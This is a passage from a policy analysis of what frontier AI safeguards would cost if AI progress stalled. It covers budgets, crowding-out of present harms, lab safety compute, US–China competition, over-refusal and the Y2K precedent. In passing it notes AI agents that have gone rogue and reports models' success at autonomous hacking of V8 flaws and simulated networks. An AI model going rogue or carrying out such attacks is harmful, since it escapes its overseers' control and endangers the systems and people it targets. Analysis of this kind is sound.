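The agencies do sometimes compete for the same money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* covers a single $81.06 billion bill that funds both the EEOC and the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. Even the $28 million requested for CAISI would be only 0.035% of that total. CAISI competes more directly with the rest of NIST. The budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programs by about $115 million overall from their 2026 level while raising CAISI's funding by $17 million. The other laboratories would therefore lose about $132 million, roughly one-eighth of which would go to CAISI. Those laboratories do measurement science, so cutting them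 does not take investigators off fraud cases.

Policy decisions can limit enforcement too. In 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close charges based on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it hurts one group more than others. Many complaints about hiring software would depend on that theory, and a larger budget would not reopen those cases.

Britain's October 2026 budget put far more into AI security than into AI's social effects. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for security, while HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. But much of the security money would still be useful if AI progress stalled. It includes £130 million for cyber defence and for finding weaknesses in the country's systems,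 and £165 million for biosecurity, which also protects against outbreaks unrelated to AI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* mentions another £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, as some already have.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

In June 2023, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of AI destroying humanity served technology companies' agenda and got in the way of regulating existing harms. Narayanan and Kapoor set similar priorities in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that if AI changes society as slowly as they expect, bias, job losses, inequality and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophes. A stall in AI progress would strengthen their argument.

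One version of the argument assumes that people can worry only so much, so fear of one danger reduces their concern about others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate social harm, or a benefit, and then rated their concern about different risks.

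The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than catastrophe did. If each experiment had about 3,600 participants in four equal groups, the uncertainty in comparing two groups would be about a tenth of a standard deviation either way. A large drop in concern about immediate harms would have been visible, though a very small one could have gone unnoticed.

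The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination. They are weaker evidence about politics, because reading a few headlines in one sitting can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Survey respondents can also say they are very worried about every issue, while newspapers have limited space on the front page and voters who write to a representative usually write about one issue.

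*Nature*'s editorial also objected that talk of existential risk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI rules. That could happen without any change in public opinion if ministers met the heads of AI companies instead of people whom an algorithm had refused a loan. Hoes and Gilardi did not test for this. Measuring it would take something like a record of whom officials met and what they discussed.

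### Lawmakers' time

American state legislatures have already acted on present harms from AI. In the year before California enacted SB 53, 38 states passed more than 100 laws on AI, mostly on consumer protection and bias. Only three states have passed laws on frontier AI.

A count like this includes only bills that passed. It would miss, for example, a tenant-screening bill that a legislator's staff never drafted because they spent the spring on a frontier AI bill. The count also gives a law that sets up a study group the same weight as one that bans a practice.

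If work on frontier AI had left legislators too little time for present harms, the effect would probably have appeared in California's 2025 session, when the state passed its frontier law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. He vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots because it might have banned them for minors altogether, and a bill on employers' use of automated decisions because he considered its notice rules too broad. Both had already passed the legislature, so they failed because he objected to their content, not because lawmakers ran out of time.

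The other two states with frontier laws also acted on present harms. In 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from acting as therapists, and New York passed safety rules for companion chatbots. But legislatures that pass many technology laws would probably pass both kinds, so these states might still have done more about present harms without the frontier bills. SB 53 was one of nearly 800 bills that Newsom signed that year, so it can hardly have taken much of the legislature's time as a whole. If time is short, it is more likely to be short for the few members and aides who understand AI well enough to write bills about it.

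Congress has so far done more on present harms. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House science committee approved Obernolte's CAISI bill in June 2026.

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit software, while its duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. This is the best case for crowding out, and someone worried about distraction could fairly say that the EU regulated the speculative dangers first. However, the EU would probably have postponed the high-risk duties even without rules for frontier models, because businesses had lobbied against them and the technical standards they depend on were late.

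### Specialist staff

People who can test a frontier model are scarcer than money or legislators' time. At the House hearing, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser, said that recruiting for government was hard, especially for testing experts, who could easily earn more in the private sector. If AISI and CAISI employ a few hundred people between them, moving even 20 specialists to another agency would noticeably help that agency and weaken the one they left.

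Agencies that deal with present harms could use some of these people. Someone who can test whether a model will help with a weapon could also test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, or whether small changes to a prompt get past its protections for children. Other parts of the agencies' work need different skills. An FTC fraud case needs investigators who can trace money and lawyers who can win in court, and the EEOC mostly needs people to interview witnesses and examine employment records.

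Specialists who could transfer to other government work might still leave. If a stall closed half of AISI's positions, many of its staff would probably go to technology companies, which pay more, and the public would lose some of its investment in their skills. A planned transfer within government would preserve more of that investment than a budget cut would.

CAISI is losing part of its value for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head after four days in April 2026, and in June it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described an office that had no permanent leader and whose staff reported to the White House. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI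 found and none that CAISI found. Because the public doesn't see the results, CAISI's testing is probably doing less good than the budget figures imply.

### The companies' own researchers and computing power

Most spending on safety research is inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing figures on how a company divides its computing. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work took about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July, and 12% of the computing for research carried out by AI. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

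*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites enough of Anthropic's accounts for a rough estimate in dollars. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $22 billion. In the first half of the year, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending. The remaining 73% covered research, model development, internal use and free users. If research took between 50% and 73% of the total, 6% of research spending would be between $670 million and $970 million a year. That is 60 to 90 times CAISI's budget, although it assumes that one week's share held for the whole year.

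A stall would make some of that research unnecessary, such as work on supervising systems far more capable than any that exist. No developer publishes how much of its safety computing goes to such problems. If a quarter did, Anthropic would be spending about $170 million to $240 million a year on computing for them.

That computing would probably go to customers rather than to research on present harms. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a developer divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. He measures customers' benefit, before discounting, as

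benefit = √(q × i × K),

where q is the quality of the model, i is the share of computing that serves customers, and K is the total amount of computing. The square root means that each extra unit of computing is worth less to customers than the one before. Gan assumes that capability research gets 50%, safety 5% and customers 45%. If customers received the safety share as well, their benefit would rise by √(50/45) − 1, or 5.4%.

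Gan's model describes very fast progress, but it also covers a later period in which capability no longer grows and developers stop spending computing to raise it. Customers could then have 95% of the computing, with the other 5% kept for safety. Giving them that 5% too would raise their benefit by only 2.6%, about half the 5.4% gain it would bring now. The gain would still be 5.4% if a developer kept spending half its computing on trying to restart progress. It would be zero if customers could not use any more computing. That is unlikely at present, given Anthropic's statement, cited by Gan, that demand has historically exceeded its capacity.

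Safety research would also keep some of its value if AI progress stalled. Gan points out that safety work can advance capability too, and a model that is better at following instructions or admitting mistakes is more useful to customers even if it is no more powerful.

The complaint that safety debates drain research effort is more about people than chips. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing. The same is probably true of most research on bias or on how chatbots affect children, which depends on access to users and records, so spare chips would not help those researchers much.

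The staff moves that companies have disclosed did not take people away from that work. The roughly 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy came from its product teams. On the earlier assumption about their pay, a full year of their time would cost $75 million, about seven times CAISI's budget. Privacy and reliability are already concerns today, so part of the engineers' work would be worth paying for even in a stall.

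It is harder to say what safety researchers would do if they had never taken up frontier risks. Many of them have the skills to make models more capable, and during rapid growth that is probably their best-paid alternative, so research on discrimination would gain little if they left safety. In a stall, capability research would offer fewer rewards and more of these people might turn to present harms, so the public would lose more by keeping them on frontier problems than it does today.

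### Testing the models that already exist

Security testing would keep much of its value, because a model's abilities are not fully known when it is released. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that readers of cyber test results should consider how much computing power the testers used. Tests that use little computing power can make a model look safer than it is, and the most informative tests may be expensive.

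Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a working attack each time it tries, and each attempt costs $100. Ten attempts cost $1,000 and have about a 10% chance of finding an attack, while 300 attempts cost $30,000 and have about a 95% chance. A criminal group could easily afford 300 attempts, so a government that paid for only ten would underestimate the danger from a model already in use.

Defenders already need testers to search for software flaws. The Straits Times reported that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026, after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. If AI progress had stalled, testers could keep searching for such flaws with the best existing models and check how quickly open-weight models were catching up.

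This work would eventually yield less. After thousands of attempts against the same model, testers learn little from the next thousand, although new prompts and tools can justify looking again. If AISI's budget stayed at £66 million a year and the unneeded share of its work rose steadily from 25% in the first year of a stall to 75% in the tenth, the waste over the decade would be about £240 million at a 5% discount rate. The same method gives about $41 million for CAISI. Both percentages are guesses, and the totals would grow if governments kept raising the budgets because they expected more dangerous models.

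## Would keeping the safeguards help China catch up?

American politicians who object to AI safeguards usually argue that if the United States holds back its own developers, Chinese developers will overtake them and China will gain in trade and military power. The loss to the United States could be larger than any other drawback of the safeguards, and it is the hardest to put a price on. Its size also depends on whether AI is still improving. If progress had stalled, Chinese developers would probably catch up whatever American companies did about safety, and the two countries would then compete on price and on how widely their businesses used AI. Few frontier safeguards affect either, but those that do could lose American companies some customers.

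### Who makes the argument

President Trump is the most frequent source of the claim that safeguards would help China catch up. In September 2026 he said he worried about ceding America's edge over China, and that winning would help address AI's risks (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). By November he had softened a little, telling CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" but did not want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gives a security reason, saying American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

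OpenAI (2025) explained the reasoning more fully in a March 2025 submission to the White House, listing "regulatory arbitrage" among China's advantages. The term means that Chinese companies benefit when rules bind only their rivals. An American state can enforce its law against a company in San Francisco much more easily than against one in Hangzhou, so state laws could raise American developers' costs and worsen their training data while Chinese competitors carried on as before. OpenAI added that the American lead was not wide and was narrowing.

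Two witnesses at a House hearing that September explained how the harm might occur. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, pointed out in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) that a developer cannot train a separate model for each state, since one training run can take months and an enormous amount of computing, so California rules on training models would change the model that every American uses. Conflicting state rules, he added, could force labs to alter their training schedules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025) that AI systems become more valuable as more people use them, so rules that split the national market would weaken American products.

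In their January Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026) complain that American startups waste engineers' time on contradictory state rules while Chinese companies follow one national framework. Both are members of the law firm Dentons' regulatory risk team.

Concern about China catching up counts against frontier safeguards only if the safeguards slow American developers, Chinese developers gain from the delay, and that gain matters for security or trade. If AI has stalled, the gain must also matter when nobody can advance further.

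### Frontier safeguards or the state patchwork?

Most of these critics were attacking the patchwork of state laws on all kinds of AI. Richardson and Tanenblatt write about hiring software and about PerceptIn, a self-driving startup that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, spent more than $344,000 on each project and went out of business. Neither example involves a frontier model. They also repeat the 17% overhead figure, which does not apply to frontier models. They welcome the executive order Trump signed in December 2025, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in general.

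OpenAI complained about 781 state bills on AI, but it also asked for protection from state rules on frontier model security, naming California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had already vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, among other duties that SB 53 left out. TechTarget reported that Google asked the White House to override "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development".

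Frazier's testimony focuses on frontier models, and Thierer's first request to Congress was to override state rules on frontier labs. But both want the federal government to regulate instead. Thierer would give CAISI more authority and money to oversee frontier safety, and is open to federal transparency rules. Sebastien Laye, an economist who attacks the patchwork of state AI laws in the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, would require the few companies that train the largest models to have safety protocols, report incidents promptly and protect whistleblowers. California already has nearly the same requirements.

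The published versions of the China argument are mostly arguments against having fifty different sets of state rules, or against states making the rules. They give less support to dropping frontier safeguards than people who quote them tend to assume.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

There is no agreed measure of the AI gap between the United States and China. Analysts usually use the gap between closed and open-weight models instead, because most leading open-weight models now come from China. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, notes that Meta's Llama models used to be the leading open-weight models. The comparison is imperfect, since some American companies also release open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep models closed.

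Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) makes a similar comparison using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table adds a visual reasoning test listed on Epoch's *Open-weight models* page and the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for two leading Chinese models on cyber tasks.

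| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, earlier average | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch's furniture-assembly test, mid-2026 | About 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

China's gap looks larger in points than in months. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, the leaders need almost seven months to gain 8 points, rather than four months. This is probably because record scores rise in jumps. In June, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

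The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared results on public tests with results on private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost half. Part of that difference may arise because testers run open-weight models through outside services, which can make the models perform worse. On the other hand, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, published 35 test results in July, and that its model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The private tests deserve more weight because a company chooses which of its own results to publish.

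A model only a few months behind can still do much worse on hard tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking ability in July. One part used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. On a simulated company network with 32 steps from first entry to full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

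The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary user of the American models would have got much less help than these scores imply.

### Do safeguards slow American developers?

No one who argues that safeguards would help China catch up has measured a slowdown. Frazier claims that state laws could disrupt training schedules, but cites OpenAI's submission, which was a forecast. The frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed do not specify how companies must train a model. The paperwork costs a large developer well under 1% of its revenue, so it can hardly slow research.

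The companies' own safeguards have caused more delay. OpenAI's two training pauses in August and September 2026 totaled 25 days. If all progress had stopped on those days, OpenAI would have lost about one point on Epoch's index, and the gap is about eight points. The actual loss was smaller because other work continued. If OpenAI lost 25 days every year and a Chinese rival kept gaining 14 points a year, the rival would need more than eight years to close the gap. Little of that delay would count as the result of an unneeded safeguard.

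Monitoring sets research back more than the pauses did. If a developer's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, applying OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead to all of it would set the developer back about 2.4 months once, without slowing later growth. The overhead is also small compared with the US lead over China in computing. In Epoch's 2025 data on large AI computing clusters, which covered only a fraction of the world's total, the United States had about 75% of the capacity and China had 15%. A 20% overhead would reduce that advantage from 5 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1.

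Chinese developers might not gain the full length of an American delay. They can improve a model by training it on answers from a stronger one, a method called distillation, and if the leader releases its model later, they get those answers later too. Lambert describes a cycle in which a new open-weight model appears every four to six months and revives the claim that open models are closer than ever. The word "perpetual" in his title suggests that they keep approaching the frontier without passing it. A month's delay in the United States might gain China only a week or two if followers depend heavily on the leaders, but it would gain China the full month if they don't.

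During rapid growth, safeguards probably shorten the United States' lead over China by weeks rather than years. This estimate could be badly wrong if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, because each week of delay would then mean about twice as much lost progress.

### What would a stall do to the race?

If the leaders stop advancing, every follower that keeps improving will catch up. At the pace of early 2026, Chinese developers would need four to seven months to match the best American models. If the gap is nearly twice as large, as private tests suggest, they would need 8 to 14 months. They might take longer, since they would have fewer advanced chips and no better models to copy from. But American companies could not extend their lead by dropping safeguards, because no further advances would be possible.

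Catching up would also get cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the cost of building a leading model has grown two to three and a half times a year. In a stall, leading models would stop improving while the price of a given amount of computing kept falling, so more Chinese companies could afford to match them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims that human-level AI is near, calls the race overplayed because both countries will have their own language models whatever happens (Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*). This argument is weak while models are improving quickly, because a country with a better model for six months can do things its rival cannot. In a stall, it is close to an accurate description of the situation.

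Bessent's security argument would also be somewhat weaker. A lead protects Americans mainly by giving defenders time to find and fix software flaws with a new model before attackers get one that can find the same flaws. In a stall, attackers would have no new abilities coming, and defenders could keep working with the best existing models. America would still have lost an advantage, since China's armed forces and intelligence services would have equally good models. But neither government could prevent that by loosening safeguards on companies.

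One exception is the search for a way out of the stall. A developer that found a way to restart progress would put its country back in the lead, and safeguards that slowed research could determine who found it first. By definition, this couldn't happen in a lasting halt. But nobody living through one could be sure it would last, so officials in both countries would probably keep acting as if the race were still under way.

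### Which safeguards affect adoption?

Adoption may have mattered more than invention all along. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain economic power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, less by inventing it first than by spreading it through many industries, which takes decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, which depended on training many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and Japan never overtook the United States.

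Ding has also argued that people overrate China's technological power because they judge it by its inventions. In a 2023 paper, he found that China's average world rank was about 14th on measures of innovation but only about 47th on measures of how well it spreads technology.

A few historical cases aren't enough to show what will happen with AI, and software spreads faster than machine tools. A new weapon can also matter before any industry has adopted the technology behind it. But the theory applies better to a stall than to rapid growth, because businesses would have years to make use of the same models.

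If Ding is right, the most harmful safeguards would be those that discourage ordinary businesses from using AI, and frontier safeguards mostly don't. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records has no duties under any of the three state frontier laws, which apply to developers. Anthropic's latest filter stops about one exchange in two thousand. If a release is delayed, the hospital has to keep using the previous model, but it probably needs staff training and better record systems more than the newest model.

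Laws on hiring software or lending are different because they bind the businesses that use AI. Critics of the patchwork therefore have a better case under Ding's theory than critics of frontier safeguards do. But those laws guard against discrimination that existing systems can cause, so they would still be needed if AI progress stalled.

Safeguards might even increase adoption. A bank is more likely to hand work to an AI agent if it trusts the agent to stay within its instructions and report its work accurately. Nobody has measured how much this affects adoption.

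The clearest example of a safeguard that cut adoption is a US government order from June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, including those living in the United States, ostensibly because of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. They advise smaller countries to hedge against a repeat, partly by using open-weight models.

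The order doesn't count toward the cost of unneeded safeguards, because the hacking ability already exists. But it may have helped Chinese developers more than all the compliance paperwork did, because it gave foreign governments a concrete reason not to depend on American models.

### Losing customers when models are equal

Customers tolerate some inconvenience while American models are clearly better. Once a stall has let a Chinese model become just as good, they may switch over a slightly lower price or a few annoying refusals.

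The price effect looks small. OpenAI's submission says the cost of using AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, a filter that adds 1% to computing costs sets a company back by less than two days, and a 20% surcharge sets it back by about a month. Prices would probably fall more slowly in a stall, so both surcharges would matter more. If several companies sold equally good models at thin profit margins, a 20% difference in computing costs could determine which of them survive. But that 20% is for monitoring a company's own agents, and most of that monitoring would remain necessary.

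Over-cautious refusals could cost American companies more than compliance. Some security specialists have already left American models for open-weight ones, including Chinese ones, and biologists who meet frequent refusals may follow. If American companies sold $100 billion of AI services a year, and 3% of that came from customers whose work often triggers refusals, losing all of them would cost $3 billion a year, about 280 times what compliance would cost eight large developers. The 3% is invented, and the loss from unneeded refusals would be smaller, because refusals on hacking guard against a present danger.

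A customer who leaves for a Chinese open-weight model doesn't necessarily send money to China, since many businesses would run it on American cloud services with American chips. But OpenAI warns in its submission that the Chinese government could force a company such as DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. OpenAI also expects China to spread its AI through the Belt and Road initiative, which invests in infrastructure abroad, by pressuring countries that need the tools. Both concerns would persist in a stall, and cheap, capable Chinese models would make China's offer more attractive to those countries.

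Companies can reduce false refusals or give vetted specialists fuller access without removing their safeguards. If they left their 2026 filters unchanged for a decade, they would probably lose many specialist users.

### What Chinese developers have to do

Trump told CBS that "China has no guardrails" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). Richardson and Tanenblatt, who are on his side of the argument, say Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation". Their description is more accurate, though China's compulsory rules deal mainly with models' output rather than catastrophic risk.

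Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if their service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set covers subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so the 5% limit does little to help biologists, but no American law limits over-refusal.

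| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Assessment and registration for many public services | None |
| Tests set by the state | Yes, mainly on political and social content | None; companies choose their own |
| Plan for catastrophic risks | Voluntary | Compulsory for large developers in three states |
| Independent audit of that plan | None | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Human-like chatbots | National rules since July 2026 | State laws, including New York's and California's |

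The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the process has not kept companies out of the market, but it does take time. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first assessment for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. American developers do not have to wait for a comparable approval. The rules on human-like services also led companies to withdraw products. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents before the rules took effect.

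Chinese companies have more freedom on severe risks such as weapons. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but they face no compulsory framework like California's.

The registration rules apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and products offered only abroad. They therefore slow adoption within China, which Ding thinks is already weak, but do much less to hinder a Chinese company that publishes an open-weight model for users abroad. An American company's refusals might be a real handicap when it competes for customers in Brazil or Indonesia. But China's rules seem to slow AI adoption by Chinese businesses at least as much as America's frontier laws slow it among American ones.

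### The weight of chip controls

American limits on chip exports burden Chinese developers much more than safeguards burden American ones. The best Nvidia chip China could buy with a license in November 2026 was the H200, which Nvidia has since followed with faster generations. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Trump suggested the United States might allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

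On 16 November the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. The new rule requires licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

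American companies also have far more money. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and about $9 billion in China, a ratio of about twelve to one. Laye cites the index for a nearly tenfold lead, but gives the American figure as about $400 billion. Chinese state spending would narrow the gap.

If AI progress stalled, export controls on chips would stop protecting America's lead in model quality, because Chinese developers would need fewer advanced chips to match models that had stopped improving than to keep up with ones that were still getting better. But companies also need chips to run their models for customers. If Chinese chips did half as much work per dollar, Chinese companies would pay twice as much for computing as their American rivals, while filters and monitoring would add at most about 21% to an American company's bill. Export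 controls would then protect American sales of hosted AI in much of the world. They would do little against competition from Chinese open-weight models, which a European bank, for example, could run on Nvidia chips.

The controls may also become less effective over time. Laye warns that they encourage rivals to develop substitutes, and the shortage of H200 orders fits that warning. After ten years of stalled progress, China might have good enough chips of its own.

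### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Safeguards would do less to help China catch up if both countries adopted similar ones. In September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the Trump administration's name for talks on AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Before their next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

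Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Mint reported that Trump said both leaders wanted regulation. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). China's commerce ministry objected to the new chip rule and threatened countermeasures. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

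None of these agreements requires a Chinese company to test a model for dangerous abilities or write a safety framework, so they do not yet reduce any disadvantage to American developers. They could matter more in a stall. An American president who believed progress had stopped at home would still hesitate to relax if Chinese laboratories might be advancing in secret, and Chinese leaders would have the same worry about American ones. If the two governments shared test results from their most capable models, each could check whether the other country's progress had stopped too. Neither has offered to share results from unreleased models. Those results would be the most useful, but also the hardest for a government to give away.

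## What happened after other warnings that came to nothing?

If officials and companies spend years preparing for a danger that never arrives, the public may ignore the next warning, even a correct one. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and it would be one of the drawbacks of keeping frontier safeguards through a stall. Governments have been through something similar at least three times, with the year 2000 computer problem, the American swine flu program of 1976 and the influenza pandemic of 2009, and official reviewers examined all three. Tornado warnings also provide evidence, because American forecasters issue so many, mostly false, that researchers can compare places with more and fewer false alarms.

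### The year 2000 problem

Computer memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored years as two digits. They expected owners to replace the software long before 2000, but many never did. A program that read "00" as 1900 might miscalculate interest, reject a valid card or stop working. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, said he did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) described a "worldwide collective crisis". Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions* reported that the committee also thought talk of the death of civilization was greatly exaggerated.

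*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives several estimates of Y2K spending. The Commerce Department estimated that American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion, or roughly $360 per person, mostly between 1995 and 1999. Two research firms put US spending higher, one at $134 billion and the other at $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ran from $320 billion to $500 billion, with the higher figure coming from a Newsweek journalist. There was no agreed method for estimating the costs, so the true totals could lie outside these ranges.

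Part of the money was not an extra cost because, as the Commerce Department noted, some firms had only brought forward purchases they would have made anyway. A firm that replaces a $1 million system two years early pays about $93,000 more in present-value terms at a 5% discount rate, but it gets the use of the new system sooner.

Hundreds of faults appeared after 1 January 2000. Medicare paid some bills late, credit card companies charged some customers twice, a spy satellite system ran below its normal standard, and emergency call systems had trouble in several places. Technicians fixed most of the faults quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

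The committee judged the effort justified and the spending necessary, because the evidence of 1998 and early 1999 had convinced its members that doing less was too risky. It is reasonable to judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, but the committee had held 35 hearings urging people to prepare and was unlikely to conclude that it had overdone things. Its own findings include an awkward one about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and lifts. In late 1998 analysts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times lower.

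The year 2000 problem seems to have improved preparedness. Many organizations discovered that they had no accurate list of their computer systems, and some documented old software for the first time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some firms in New York credited their year 2000 contingency plans with helping them reopen. Many people now remember the problem as a hoax, but there is little survey evidence that it made them take other technical warnings less seriously.

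The precautions also ended promptly, partly because everyone knew in advance when the danger would be over. The committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, two months after the date it had been preparing for. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* contrasted this with the tendency of temporary government committees to become permanent.

### Was there nothing to prevent, or did prevention work?

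The Y2K bug caused little disruption in January 2000, perhaps because the danger was never large, or perhaps because engineers had removed it in time. The lack of disruption alone does little to show which explanation is right.

When a predicted harm does not appear, almost all the information about whether the danger was real comes from places that did not prepare. Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, the harm occurs 10% of the time with good precautions and 90% of the time without any. When everyone takes precautions and nothing happens, the probability that the danger was real falls only from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or 47%. When nobody takes precautions and nothing happens, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 9%.

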